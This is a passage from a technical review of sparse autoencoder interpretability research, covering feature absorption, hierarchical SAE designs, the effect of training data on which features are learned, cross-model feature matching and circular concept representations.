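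Directions can also overlap when no features have merged. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features with similar effects on the model's predictions have similar directions. For example, features for full stops in different contexts might all make a capital letter more likely at the start of the next word. A network could also have a single unit for Einstein whose direction lies close to "scientist" because both make words about physics more likely. A meta-SAE would find a "scientist" part whether the Einstein feature was a compound or a single unit. Researchers have to examine how later layers use the direction to tell which it is.

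Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent compound features from forming by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 large and penalising the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its features. The ordinary SAE had one feature for both meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a separate feature for each. Splitting such a feature is an improvement, since the two meanings have little in common beyond their spelling. Levinson concedes that a compound such as "Einstein" may still be a good use of a dictionary element.

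The average benefit was small. An automatic score for how well explanations fit the features rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 51.6% of matched features improved. The average correlation between features' firing was 7.5% lower than in one ordinary SAE. But that SAE averaged $2.27 \times 10^{-3}$, while four other ordinary SAEs averaged $2.15 \times 10^{-3}$, so the reduction may be closer to 2%. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

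With the strongest penalty, the error rose by 13% to 20% and features fired together more often. Levinson concludes that the penalty was forcing apart even directions whose similarity reflected real structure in the data. An SAE can therefore have too few compounds as well as too many, and how easily a meta-SAE rebuilds a feature doesn't indicate which is the case.

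## Broad features that lose cases to narrow ones

A wider dictionary can keep a broad feature but change which inputs activate it. In absorption, for example, a "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion" because a "lion" feature activates instead.

*A is for Absorption* documents a case in Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, one feature fired on tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that were correct with the share of S tokens it found, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier applied directly to the activations) detected the S. A feature for "short", "SHORT" and other variants fired instead.

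The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly on this token, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed it, the model's preference for answering "S" fell far more than when they removed any other feature. Removing everything in the feature except its component along the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information about the S, which the dictionary had stored in the "short" feature.

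### Why training favours absorption

The labrador example showed that full absorption lowers the L1 penalty, and partial absorption does so too. Take a parent concept with direction $p$ and a child concept with direction $c$. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, both concepts have strength 1 when present, and the child occurs only with the parent. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the amount of the parent's direction that the child's feature has taken over. The parent's feature still points along $p$, while the child's now points along $c + \delta p$. An input that contains both concepts is

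$$p + c = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p)$$

so the SAE can reconstruct it exactly for any $\delta$. If the child's decoder column has length 1, the total strength of the two features is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, where the parent's feature is inactive whenever the child is present. More absorption therefore always lowers the penalty. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent's encoder row is $p - \delta c$, its feature has strength 1 on $p$ alone and $1-\delta$ on $p + c$.

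The proof by Chanin and colleagues uses the same construction but lets the child's decoder column be longer than 1. The total then falls from 2 to 1, which exaggerates the size of the saving but doesn't change its direction.

In a TopK SAE, partial absorption frees none of the $k$ places, because both features are still active for any $\delta$ below 1. Full absorption frees one place, which helps only if another feature can use it.

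Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with four perpendicular concepts and an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one concept (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), and it became partial when the parent's strength varied slightly. With both concepts at strength 1, the parent's feature fired at 0.22 and the child's at 1.27, matching the formulas for $\delta = 0.78$. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its feature did not fire.

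Exact absorption requires the parent to be at least $\delta$ times as strong as the child on every input. Otherwise the parent's feature would need a negative strength to correct the reconstruction. Peng and colleagues assume in their theorem on hierarchies that a child can be much stronger than its parent, which rules out exact absorption. The theoretical disagreement is therefore partly about how strengths vary in real networks. For a single token such as "short", the strengths of the word and its first letter probably vary little, so absorption may be unusually easy in spelling.

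The derivation also shows why comparing decoder directions can miss absorption. The parent's column remains $p$ however many children absorb it, so it would match its counterpart in another dictionary with a cosine of 1. The child's column changes, but even at full absorption its cosine with $c$ is 0.707, just above the usual threshold for a match.

Encoder rows are more informative than decoder directions. If a parent has fully lost $n$ perpendicular children, the cosine between its old and new encoder rows is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, or 0.58 for two children. Paulo and Belrose's strict test also compares encoder rows, so it could reject a match that decoder directions alone would accept, because a feature can keep its direction while the cases it covers change.

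### Measuring the missing cases

To measure absorption, researchers need to know when a feature should have fired. First letters are convenient because the right answer is never in doubt. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and trained a probe for each letter. They then measured absorption as follows:

1. Find the feature or small group of features that best identifies the letter.
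2. Collect the tokens on which all of these features are silent but the probe is correct.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's choice of the right letter on those tokens.
4. Count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0, on the scale of the model's output scores.

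The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly identifies. The cosine threshold is weak, since a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would pass it about one time in nine. Most of the evidence comes from the effect on the model's answer.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary width and fell as more features were active. They consider the measured rate an underestimate because their method misses parent features that fire weakly and cases in which several features share the absorbed information. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and changing the original token has little effect.

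*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, adapted the measure to cover all layers and partial absorption. The new version measures how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes, instead of removing features and measuring the effect (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). It can find more cases, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

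Allowing more active features reduces absorption but makes the features less precise. In the Gemma dictionaries, first-letter features in sparse SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with more active features, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. None of the SAEs matched the probes, and Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the width or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem.

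### The letter "a" disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width, predicting that lost broad features return in larger dictionaries. They tested this on the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models, using three hierarchies with labels known in advance: word prefixes, city locations, and species classification. For each label, they chose the single feature and firing threshold that identified it best on one part of the data, then computed the F1 score on the rest.

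At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features. The largest dictionaries were also better at recovering parents and their children at the same time. These results are hard to explain if wider dictionaries only replace broad features with narrow ones.

The prefix "a" shows the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best "a" feature in a Gemini dictionary fired:

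| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead. The "a" feature's direction had hardly changed, though. Its coefficient against the "a" direction in the widest dictionary was 0.91 at a width of 512 and 0.92 at 2,048. At 131,072, the "a" feature covered nearly all the words again, and the two-letter features still existed.

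When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest, the dip disappeared. The derivation may explain why. At a width of 2,048, the features for "ab", "ap" and "as" contained about 0.4 times as much of the "a" direction as of their own. With $\delta = 0.4$, the parent's feature would still have a strength of 0.6, which might not put it among the 32 strongest features but could put it among the 128 strongest. The larger $k$ also changes what the SAE learns, so this may be only part of the explanation.

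The loss of a broad feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the broad concept. Comparing only the dictionaries with 512 and 2,048 features, for example, could wrongly suggest that the embedding model has no general representation of words starting with "a". The embedding model was the same throughout, and a larger $k$ was enough to restore the feature. The appearance of narrow features is better evidence, at least that the activations distinguish the narrower cases, as with letters and digits in base64.

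The results for Gemma and the embedding models do not directly contradict each other. The Gemma dictionaries had at most about 65,000 features, which may be too few for broad features to return, so absorption could still be rising with width. Embedding models also represent whole texts, while the Gemma tests concerned single tokens. But in Gemma, a larger $k$ also made broad features less precise, so it is risky to assume that raising $k$ will restore them without drawbacks.

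### Dictionaries with several levels

Instead of hoping that broad features will survive in an ordinary SAE, researchers have changed the training objective or the encoder to protect them. The loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of its nested parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m_l} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $m_l$ is the number of features in part $l$. If "starts with S" is in the first part and "short" comes later, the first part has to reconstruct "short" without the narrow feature. If the parent feature, "starts with S", didn't fire, that reconstruction would lack the S direction, which would raise the first part's squared error by 1 in the example with perpendicular concepts. Full absorption would reduce an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ by only 0.059, so it no longer lowers the total loss. This protection depends on the order,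 because a child can still absorb a parent in the same part.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, at a width of about 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption and on four tests of how well features detect or separate concepts. Their advantage grew with width. They were slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction, so selecting SAEs by reconstruction error would have favoured dictionaries with more absorption.

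Matryoshka SAEs introduce their own distortion. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. A standard SAE and a BatchTopK SAE absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate, but its features for siblings pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions.

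A short calculation suggests why. If a parent always occurs with one of three equally common children, the best single direction for the first part is the parent plus the average of the children. Each child's feature then has to add the difference between that child and the average. If the children are perpendicular, any two of these differences have a cosine of −0.5. The SAE has therefore recovered the right tree but not its concepts' directions.

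Costa and colleagues proposed the matching-pursuit SAE, which chooses features one at a time. The encoder finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. After it subtracts a parent, the remainder is perpendicular to that parent, so the encoder can search for the child without interference. In the simulation, this SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings as long as the siblings' directions were not too similar.

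This procedure does not rule out absorption, however. Suppose the dictionary also contains a merged feature along $p + c$. For an input with both concepts, the merged feature's fit is $\sqrt{2}$, compared with 1 for either concept's own feature, so the encoder picks the merged feature first and has nothing left to reconstruct. Whether such features form depends on training. Costa and colleagues tested their SAE mainly on vision and vision-language models, where it reconstructed activations better than other SAEs. They present it as a way to study hierarchical structure, not as a generally superior SAE.

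Its success on a simulated tree did not carry over to a language model. When Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-2 small in *Tree SAE*, they found more absorption and splitting than in a TopK SAE, even though it had the best reconstruction of the four types they compared.

Their own design, the Tree SAE, gives features explicit parents. The encoder sets a child's strength to zero unless its parent is active:

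$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Features in the top layer have no such restriction. The loss adds up the errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so parents have to be useful before their children contribute. The right parent for each child is unknown at the start, so training periodically moves dead children to other parents. It favours parents that have accumulated a large error because they are active often or reconstruct poorly.

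The rule prevents a feature from absorbing cases from its assigned parent. If the "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short", a "short" feature below it could not activate either. A feature elsewhere in the tree could still activate on "short" in place of the "starts with S" feature.

On GPT-2 small, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs with about 24,000 features had similar scores for absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. The Tree SAE also had a lower reconstruction error than the other two, but it had many dead features.

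*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary dictionary and adds a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularisation, which discourages an SAE from using several features with similar directions for the same concept across a batch of inputs. The penalty has to cover multiple inputs because a fully absorbed parent and its child never fire on the same one. Within a batch, the "starts with S" feature may fire on "snake" while the "short" feature, whose direction now contains part of "starts with S", fires on "short".

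Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, without a loss in reconstruction quality. The method can be added to existing types of SAE. Its premise is that similar directions usually indicate a concept that the SAE has divided badly. Levinson's results with the strongest meta-SAE penalty are a reason to doubt that premise.

### Finding a hierarchy or building one in

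A hierarchy in a dictionary may come from the network or from the design of the SAE. In a Tree SAE, a child feature fires only when its parent does, whatever the activations look like. Researchers also choose the number of levels (Cao and colleagues trained versions with two and four), so a four-level tree is not evidence that GPT-2 organises concepts in four levels.

If an SAE trained with an L1 penalty shows no feature hierarchy, the network may still have one, because Dorrell proved that this objective removes parent–child pairs. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which the broad feature becomes a category for everything the narrow features leave over.

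Ordinary TopK SAEs impose neither pattern so directly, so Peng and colleagues' results are more informative. Besides testing known labels, they looked for hierarchies in the widest Gemini dictionary by analysing which features fire together. They found 114,762 parent–child pairs. One chain led from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

But co-firing can produce false parent-child pairs. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for times, which was active on words such as "today" and "morning". It appeared to be the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly whenever the political feature did, so the pair passed the usual test. They also found a feature that was active on 20% of tokens, had no clear meaning and seemed to be the parent of many unrelated features.

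The choice of text can create false pairs too. Dorrell took an SAE trained mostly on English text and ran it on French Wikipedia. A feature that had represented French loan words fired on much of the text, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" fired. The two looked like parent and child on French text but not on English.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. They train a probe to detect when the child's feature fires, then check whether the parent's and child's decoder directions are both among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe's direction. More pairs passed from Tree SAEs than from the other SAEs. This supports the claim that the tree contains meaningful relations, but the comparison favours the Tree SAE because its loss trains parents and children to reconstruct the child's concept together. Training the same tree on a network with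 random weights and counting how many pairs still pass would be a useful control.

Known labels avoid some of this circularity because the hierarchy comes from outside the dictionary. But a feature that detects all words starting with "a" shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. In the experiment on "short", the probe learned its direction from many words that start with S, and the part of the "short" feature along that direction affected the model's answer. So for this task, Gemma was using a general "starts with S" direction on a word where the dictionary's "starts with S" feature did not activate.

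## Changing the training data

Researchers also choose the text they train a dictionary on. They usually can't use the model's own training data, because few developers publish it, so they use web pages, instructions, or questions and answers. If features are units of the model, two good dictionaries trained on different text should share many features. Researchers can vary the amount of text, its domain, and how familiar it is to the model, and each of these could change the features for a different reason.

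### The amount of text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They randomly sampled the smaller training sets from the same stream of web text, so the domain stayed the same.

Reconstruction was nearly as good with 1% of the data. The score measures how well the model predicts the next token from the SAE's reconstruction, where 1 means as well as from the original activations and 0 means as badly as with all activations set to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored 0.007 lower than the reference on average, and those trained on 50 million scored 0.002 lower.

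The features were much less similar. The table gives the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test of encoder rows and decoder directions at the usual threshold of 0.7:

| Model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Standard L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
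| Qwen3-8B | Standard L1 | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | Standard L1 | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Many of the features that failed were still fairly close to their partners. For Qwen3-8B at 50 million activations, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the share of BatchTopK features that passed from 49% to 73%.

Part of this similarity may arise because the SAEs seem to have started from the same initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features from a 5-million SAE and its reference, and two of the pairs have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would almost never happen with independent initial weights. One of these two pairs matches a feature for the word "average" with one for LaTeX code and mathematical formatting, and their mean cosine is below 0.2, so they may have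 only their starting point in common. A shared start should also make dictionaries more alike, so it can't explain why so few features passed the strict test.

Too little training might explain why the SAEs trained on fewer activations learned different features. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that the SAEs used each selected activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because at 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs were shorter, more passes over the same text might have reduced the differences.

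It is also unclear how high the figures could go. Two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained for Pythia-160M on 8 billion tokens shared 42% of their features. If two of the 500-million references with different seeds shared about as many, the 14.9% for Pythia-160M would be more than a third of the achievable maximum. Settling this requires a second reference with another seed.

### Why good scores don't imply the same features

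Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that shows what is missing between a good loss and the same features. Let $R$ be an SAE's expected loss on all text from the stream and $R^*$ the lowest possible value. Let $a$ be the largest gap, over all possible SAEs, between the expected loss and the average loss on the training sample. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on that sample. The trained SAE then satisfies

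$$R - R^* \le 2a + \eta.$$

More text reduces $a$ and better training reduces $\eta$, so the loss approaches its best value. To draw conclusions about the features, we also need to know how much the loss rises when the features are wrong. Suppose every dictionary that differs from the best one by at least $\varepsilon$ has a loss at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ higher. Once $2a + \eta$ is below $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the trained dictionary is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The same argument applies to an SAE trained on a sample and one trained on everything, so with enough text both learn the same features.

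The theorem assumes identifiability, meaning that there is one best dictionary. If several very different dictionaries are equally good, $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is zero for large differences and no amount of text will make the features agree. If $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is positive but tiny, an SAE can have an almost perfect loss long before its features are right. That would explain the small gaps in reconstruction and the large gaps in matching, although too little training could also produce this pattern.

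Tests of individual features can also miss differences between dictionaries. To measure how well an SAE has isolated a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, researchers pick the one feature out of thousands that detects it best. Two dictionaries can both contain a good detector without having the same one, and the test ignores nearly all the other features. For Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations did better on this test than their references, with an accuracy of 0.70 against 0.67 for one value of $k$ and 0.74 against 0.65 for the other, but only about 1% of features passed the strict matching test.

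More training data can worsen an SAE's absorption score. For Gemma's standard SAEs, average measured absorption was 0.098 higher in the reference SAEs than in those trained on 5 million activations. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty, so an SAE closer to the optimum may absorb more. A researcher who used this score to choose the amount of data would stop early, while the features were still changing.

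The choice of which activations to keep also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million activations from Gemma, farthest-point sampling raised the average activation length by 29%. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but their features were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons. Farthest-point sampling makes unusual activations more common than they are in the stream. This changes the optimum, so the theorem no longer implies that the features will converge to those of the reference. Taking text from another domain also changes how often each concept occurs.

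### Text from another domain

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five mixes of text for each of the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. The full mix contained 13 datasets. For the other four, they left out a multilingual dataset and divided the remaining twelve into two groups of six, once by whether a dataset was based on Wikipedia and once at random:

| Mix | Texts | From the Wikipedia-based datasets |
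|---|---|---|
| Full | 90 million | 47%, plus 31% from the multilingual dataset |
| Wikipedia | 42 million | 100% |
| No Wikipedia | 20 million | 0% |
| Random half 1 | 37 million | 84% |
| Random half 2 | 25 million | 44% |

The SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions at a threshold of 0.7, depending on the model and the pair of mixes. When Peng and colleagues correlated activations instead, they found matches for 22% to 49% of Gemini features and 29% to 61% of Nemotron features.

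The range is hard to interpret because eight of the ten pairs have texts in common. For example, 84% of the texts in the first random half are also in the Wikipedia mix. The other two pairs, each made by dividing the twelve datasets in two, compare SAEs that had no datasets in common. Even these SAEs shared at least 26% of their directions, since that is the minimum over all pairs.

The random halves also differ in domain, because Peng and colleagues assigned whole datasets to each half. One half has almost twice the other's proportion of Wikipedia-based text. The comparison therefore combines a change of texts with a change of domain, though a smaller one than in the division by Wikipedia, which makes the change of domain as large as possible. To isolate the effect of using different texts, researchers would have to shuffle all the texts together before splitting them.

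As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. PCA directions from different mixes matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. This is evidence against the explanation that the mixes are so similar that any method would find the same directions. But it doesn't establish that the mixes are very different, because PCA can be very sensitive to small changes in the data. If activations vary almost equally along two PCA directions, a slight change can rotate both within the plane they span.

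A more useful baseline would be a second SAE trained on the same mix with a different seed. The Gemini dictionaries that Peng and colleagues retrained provide this for the full mix, but only at other widths. There, 87% of directions matched at 4,096 features and 55% at 32,768. If the share falls steadily with each doubling of the width, it would be about 65% at 16,384. Compared with that baseline, different text would make little difference for the most similar pair (59%) but would remove more than half of the matches for the least similar (26%). The 65% is an interpolation, however, and $k$ also changed between those widths. The smaller mixes could also have lower baselines.

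With several seeds for each mix, researchers could also tell whether an individual feature varies because of the text or for other reasons. A feature that recurs in every Wikipedia run and no other run depends on the text, while one that recurs in half of the runs on every mix is unstable for other reasons. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with only one run per mix.

The recovery principle predicts that two SAEs will share the concepts that occur often in both of their training mixes. Peng and colleagues tested this by measuring how often each feature fired on both mixes and taking the lower of the two frequencies. For mixes that shared no datasets, this minimum predicted well whether a feature had a match, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93. But frequent features also tend to recur when only the seed changes, so a more specific test would take features that are equally frequent in their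 own mix and check whether those that are rare in the other mix match less often.

An informal comparison of SAEs for GPT-2 small suggests that the text can matter more than the seed or the type of SAE. With 12,288 features, best-cosine matching gave these results:

| What changed | Share of features with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed | 55–56% |
| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Number of active features, $k$ | 33–56% |
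| Training text | 6–29% |

The lowest figures for text involve TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that is extremely different from web pages. But the figure was only 29% even between the Pile and RedPajama, which are both broad collections. The effect of width is harder to rank because it depends on the direction of the comparison. Between 78% and 89% of the features in a dictionary of 3,072 had a match in one of 12,288, but only 22% to 26% did in the other direction, where one-to-one matching could have matched at most 25%. The SAEs still reconstructed activations from each other's training text reasonably well, so on GPT-2 too, a dictionary can be useful on new text even if it lacks the features that training on that text would have produced.

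### Text that the model wrote

The training texts compared so far may also have differed in how well the model could handle them. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *FaithfulSAE* that SAEs become unstable and learn spurious features when their training text is too unfamiliar or too difficult for the model. They therefore had each model write the text for training its SAEs, prompted only with the token that marks the start of a text. This produced about 100 million tokens for most models. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on this text and counted the decoder directions that matched one-to-one at 0.7.

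For Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text, and 13% to 22% when trained on three datasets of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the shares were 71.5% with the model's own text and 71.4%, 71.3% and 61% with the instruction datasets. Text generated by the other Pythia model also gave lower shares than the model's own text. With only two seeds per condition, differences of a tenth of a percentage point are too small to interpret, but the larger ones fit the hypothesis.

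Web text doesn't fit it:

| Model | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model's own text gave less agreement than the Pile for all five models and less than FineWeb for four. Cho and colleagues think this is because web text is already familiar to these models and the generated text was not varied enough. Gemma's texts, for instance, began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary. A lack of variety could also explain the results for instructions, since collections of instructions often have a uniform format. The experiments don't vary familiarity and variety separately. Changing the text affected agreement much less than changing the model did. Agreement fell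 from over 50% in the smallest models to about 10% in the largest, where 150 million tokens may have been too few.

To measure spurious features, Cho and colleagues ran the models on random sequences of tokens. They call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of this input, and they define the Fake Feature Ratio as the share of fake features in the dictionary. For five of seven models, SAEs trained on text the model generated had a lower ratio than SAEs trained on web text. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile.

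The test cannot show that a feature is "fake." A model might well represent that its input is incoherent or that a token is rare, and a feature for either would be active on random tokens. A feature that picks up a quirk of the training text, such as a website's standard footer, would pass the test because it would almost never be active on random tokens.

The test also can't flag more than a small part of a dictionary. If frequency is measured per token, the frequencies of all features in a TopK SAE add up to at most $k$, so fewer than $10k$ features can exceed 10%. In these SAEs, with $k$ between 48 and 80, that is at most 3% to 5% of the features. These features can't account for most of the disagreement between seeds, which affected 29% to 91% of the features, depending on the model.

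Lower agreement between seeds did not make the SAEs worse in other respects. When Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' output, the SAEs trained on the model's own text gave the best results in 12 of 18 cases. These SAEs also preserved the model's predictions more consistently across different kinds of text than the FineWeb SAEs did. As with the amount of data, researchers have to measure usefulness and recurrence separately.

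### Concepts that are absent and concepts that are rare

A dictionary may lack a feature for a concept because the model does not represent the concept, or because the concept appeared too few times in the SAE's training data. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens. A random sample of 5 million tokens has a 61% chance of not containing it, while a sample of 500 million contains it about 50 times. The model is the same in both cases. Even 50 examples may not be enough for the concept to get its own feature, because a dictionary of limited width reduces its training loss more by representing common concepts.

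In Peng and colleagues' mixes, for example, only the full mix includes the multilingual dataset, which has passages in languages such as Thai and Telugu. An SAE trained on one of the other mixes could easily lack a feature for Thai, but that wouldn't mean the embedding model doesn't represent Thai. Training the SAE on text the model generates doesn't avoid the problem, since a model may understand a language that it hardly ever writes without a prompt.

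To tell the two cases apart, researchers can collect texts that contain the concept and train a linear probe to detect it in the model's activations. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain the information, and the dictionary has missed it or spread it over several features. If researchers then retrain the SAE with more of these texts and a feature for the concept appears, the feature was missing because of the data. If the probe fails, the concept may be absent, or it may have a form that a linear probe can't detect.

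Training an SAE for a task or domain applies the same idea to a whole group of concepts. A legal concept that is rare on the web may be common in court opinions, so an SAE trained on opinions is more likely to give it a feature. Concepts from other domains become rare in turn, so the specialised dictionary isn't a better inventory of the model. A concept that is present to the same degree in every text, such as "legal language", may be absorbed into the SAE's constant offset $b$ and get no feature.

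Specialised text can also make concepts harder to separate. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees the same tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree somewhere else. A merged feature like this would recur with every seed on the specialised text but could split into two on a broader mix. Recurrence across domains is therefore stronger evidence for a feature than recurrence across seeds. Failure to recur across domains is weak evidence against a feature unless the concept was common in both texts.

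### Features in different models

Researchers have also looked for the same features in different models. They can't compare decoder directions, because each model has its own activation space, so they compare when the features fire. Peng and colleagues matched about 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 features in their widest Gemini dictionary with Nemotron features at a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The matches include features for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and milkvetch plants. Both SAEs were trained on almost the same texts, so some of the agreement may come from the texts. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also paired features by correlation, for example between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, but then compared how the paired features were arranged in each model.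 One measure checks whether two features that are close together in one model have matches that are close together in the other. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than for random pairings. However, they first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common. The similarity therefore applies to features that already had a recognisable match, and it doesn't measure how many features the models share.

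## Concepts that fill a subspace or a curve

The comparisons so far match features one at a time, as if each concept had a single direction. But some concepts have ordered values: Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and orange lies between red and yellow. A model could represent such values as points on a curve or surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. If two SAEs divide the same manifold in different places, their features will differ even though the model represents only one concept.

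### Days, temperatures and colours

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined each group's combined reconstructions. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's reconstructions formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and another's formed a circle with the months in order.

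They also defined when such a shape counts as a single two-dimensional unit, which they call irreducible. A shape is reducible if the axes can be rotated so that the two coordinates are statistically independent (as latitude and longitude might be) or belong to parts that never occur together (like separate directions for breeds of dog). A circle with evenly spread points is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to at most two values.

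In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They varied one value in a fixed sentence, such as the number in "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and used PCA to view the activations in a few dimensions. Temperatures and ages lay along curved lines, days around a circle, and about 900 colours on a bowl-shaped surface with the hues in a ring.

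A likely reason is that neighbouring values occur in similar text, so training gives them similar activations. Curvature also makes middle values easier to pick out, because a middle value such as "warm" can score highest along some direction. On a straight line, any linear read-out is highest at one of the ends.

To check that the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues moved the activation for one prompt step by step through the average activations of successive ranges of values. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "nice" and "hot" changed smoothly and predictably, so this part of the activation does affect the output. But the smoothness is weak evidence that the unit is the whole shape rather than a set of separate directions, because each step ran between neighbouring averages and small changes to an activation usually have small effects. Even if Wednesday and Thursday had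 separate directions, the answer would shift gradually from one to the other.

### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose the values of a concept are spread evenly around a circle, and a dictionary has six directions in the circle's plane, spaced 60 degrees apart. A second dictionary has the same six directions rotated by 30 degrees. With one active feature per input, each dictionary loses 8.7% of the squared length on average. With two active features, both reconstruct every point exactly, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity is a reason to prefer one dictionary over the other.

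Whether they share features depends on the matching rule. At a threshold of 0.7, and for a concept that is rare in the text, the results are:

| Rule | Similarity of closest pairs | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine between directions | 0.87 | 6 of 6 |
| Exclusive matching of directions | 0.87, but every feature has two partners | 0 of 6 |
| Correlation of activations, one active feature | 0.50 | 0 of 6 |
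| Correlation of activations, two active features | 0.74 | 6 of 6 |

With one active feature, a feature and its closest partner share only half of their inputs. By Li's formula, the squared difference between their contributions is 1.14 times the size of one contribution, even though their directions match well.

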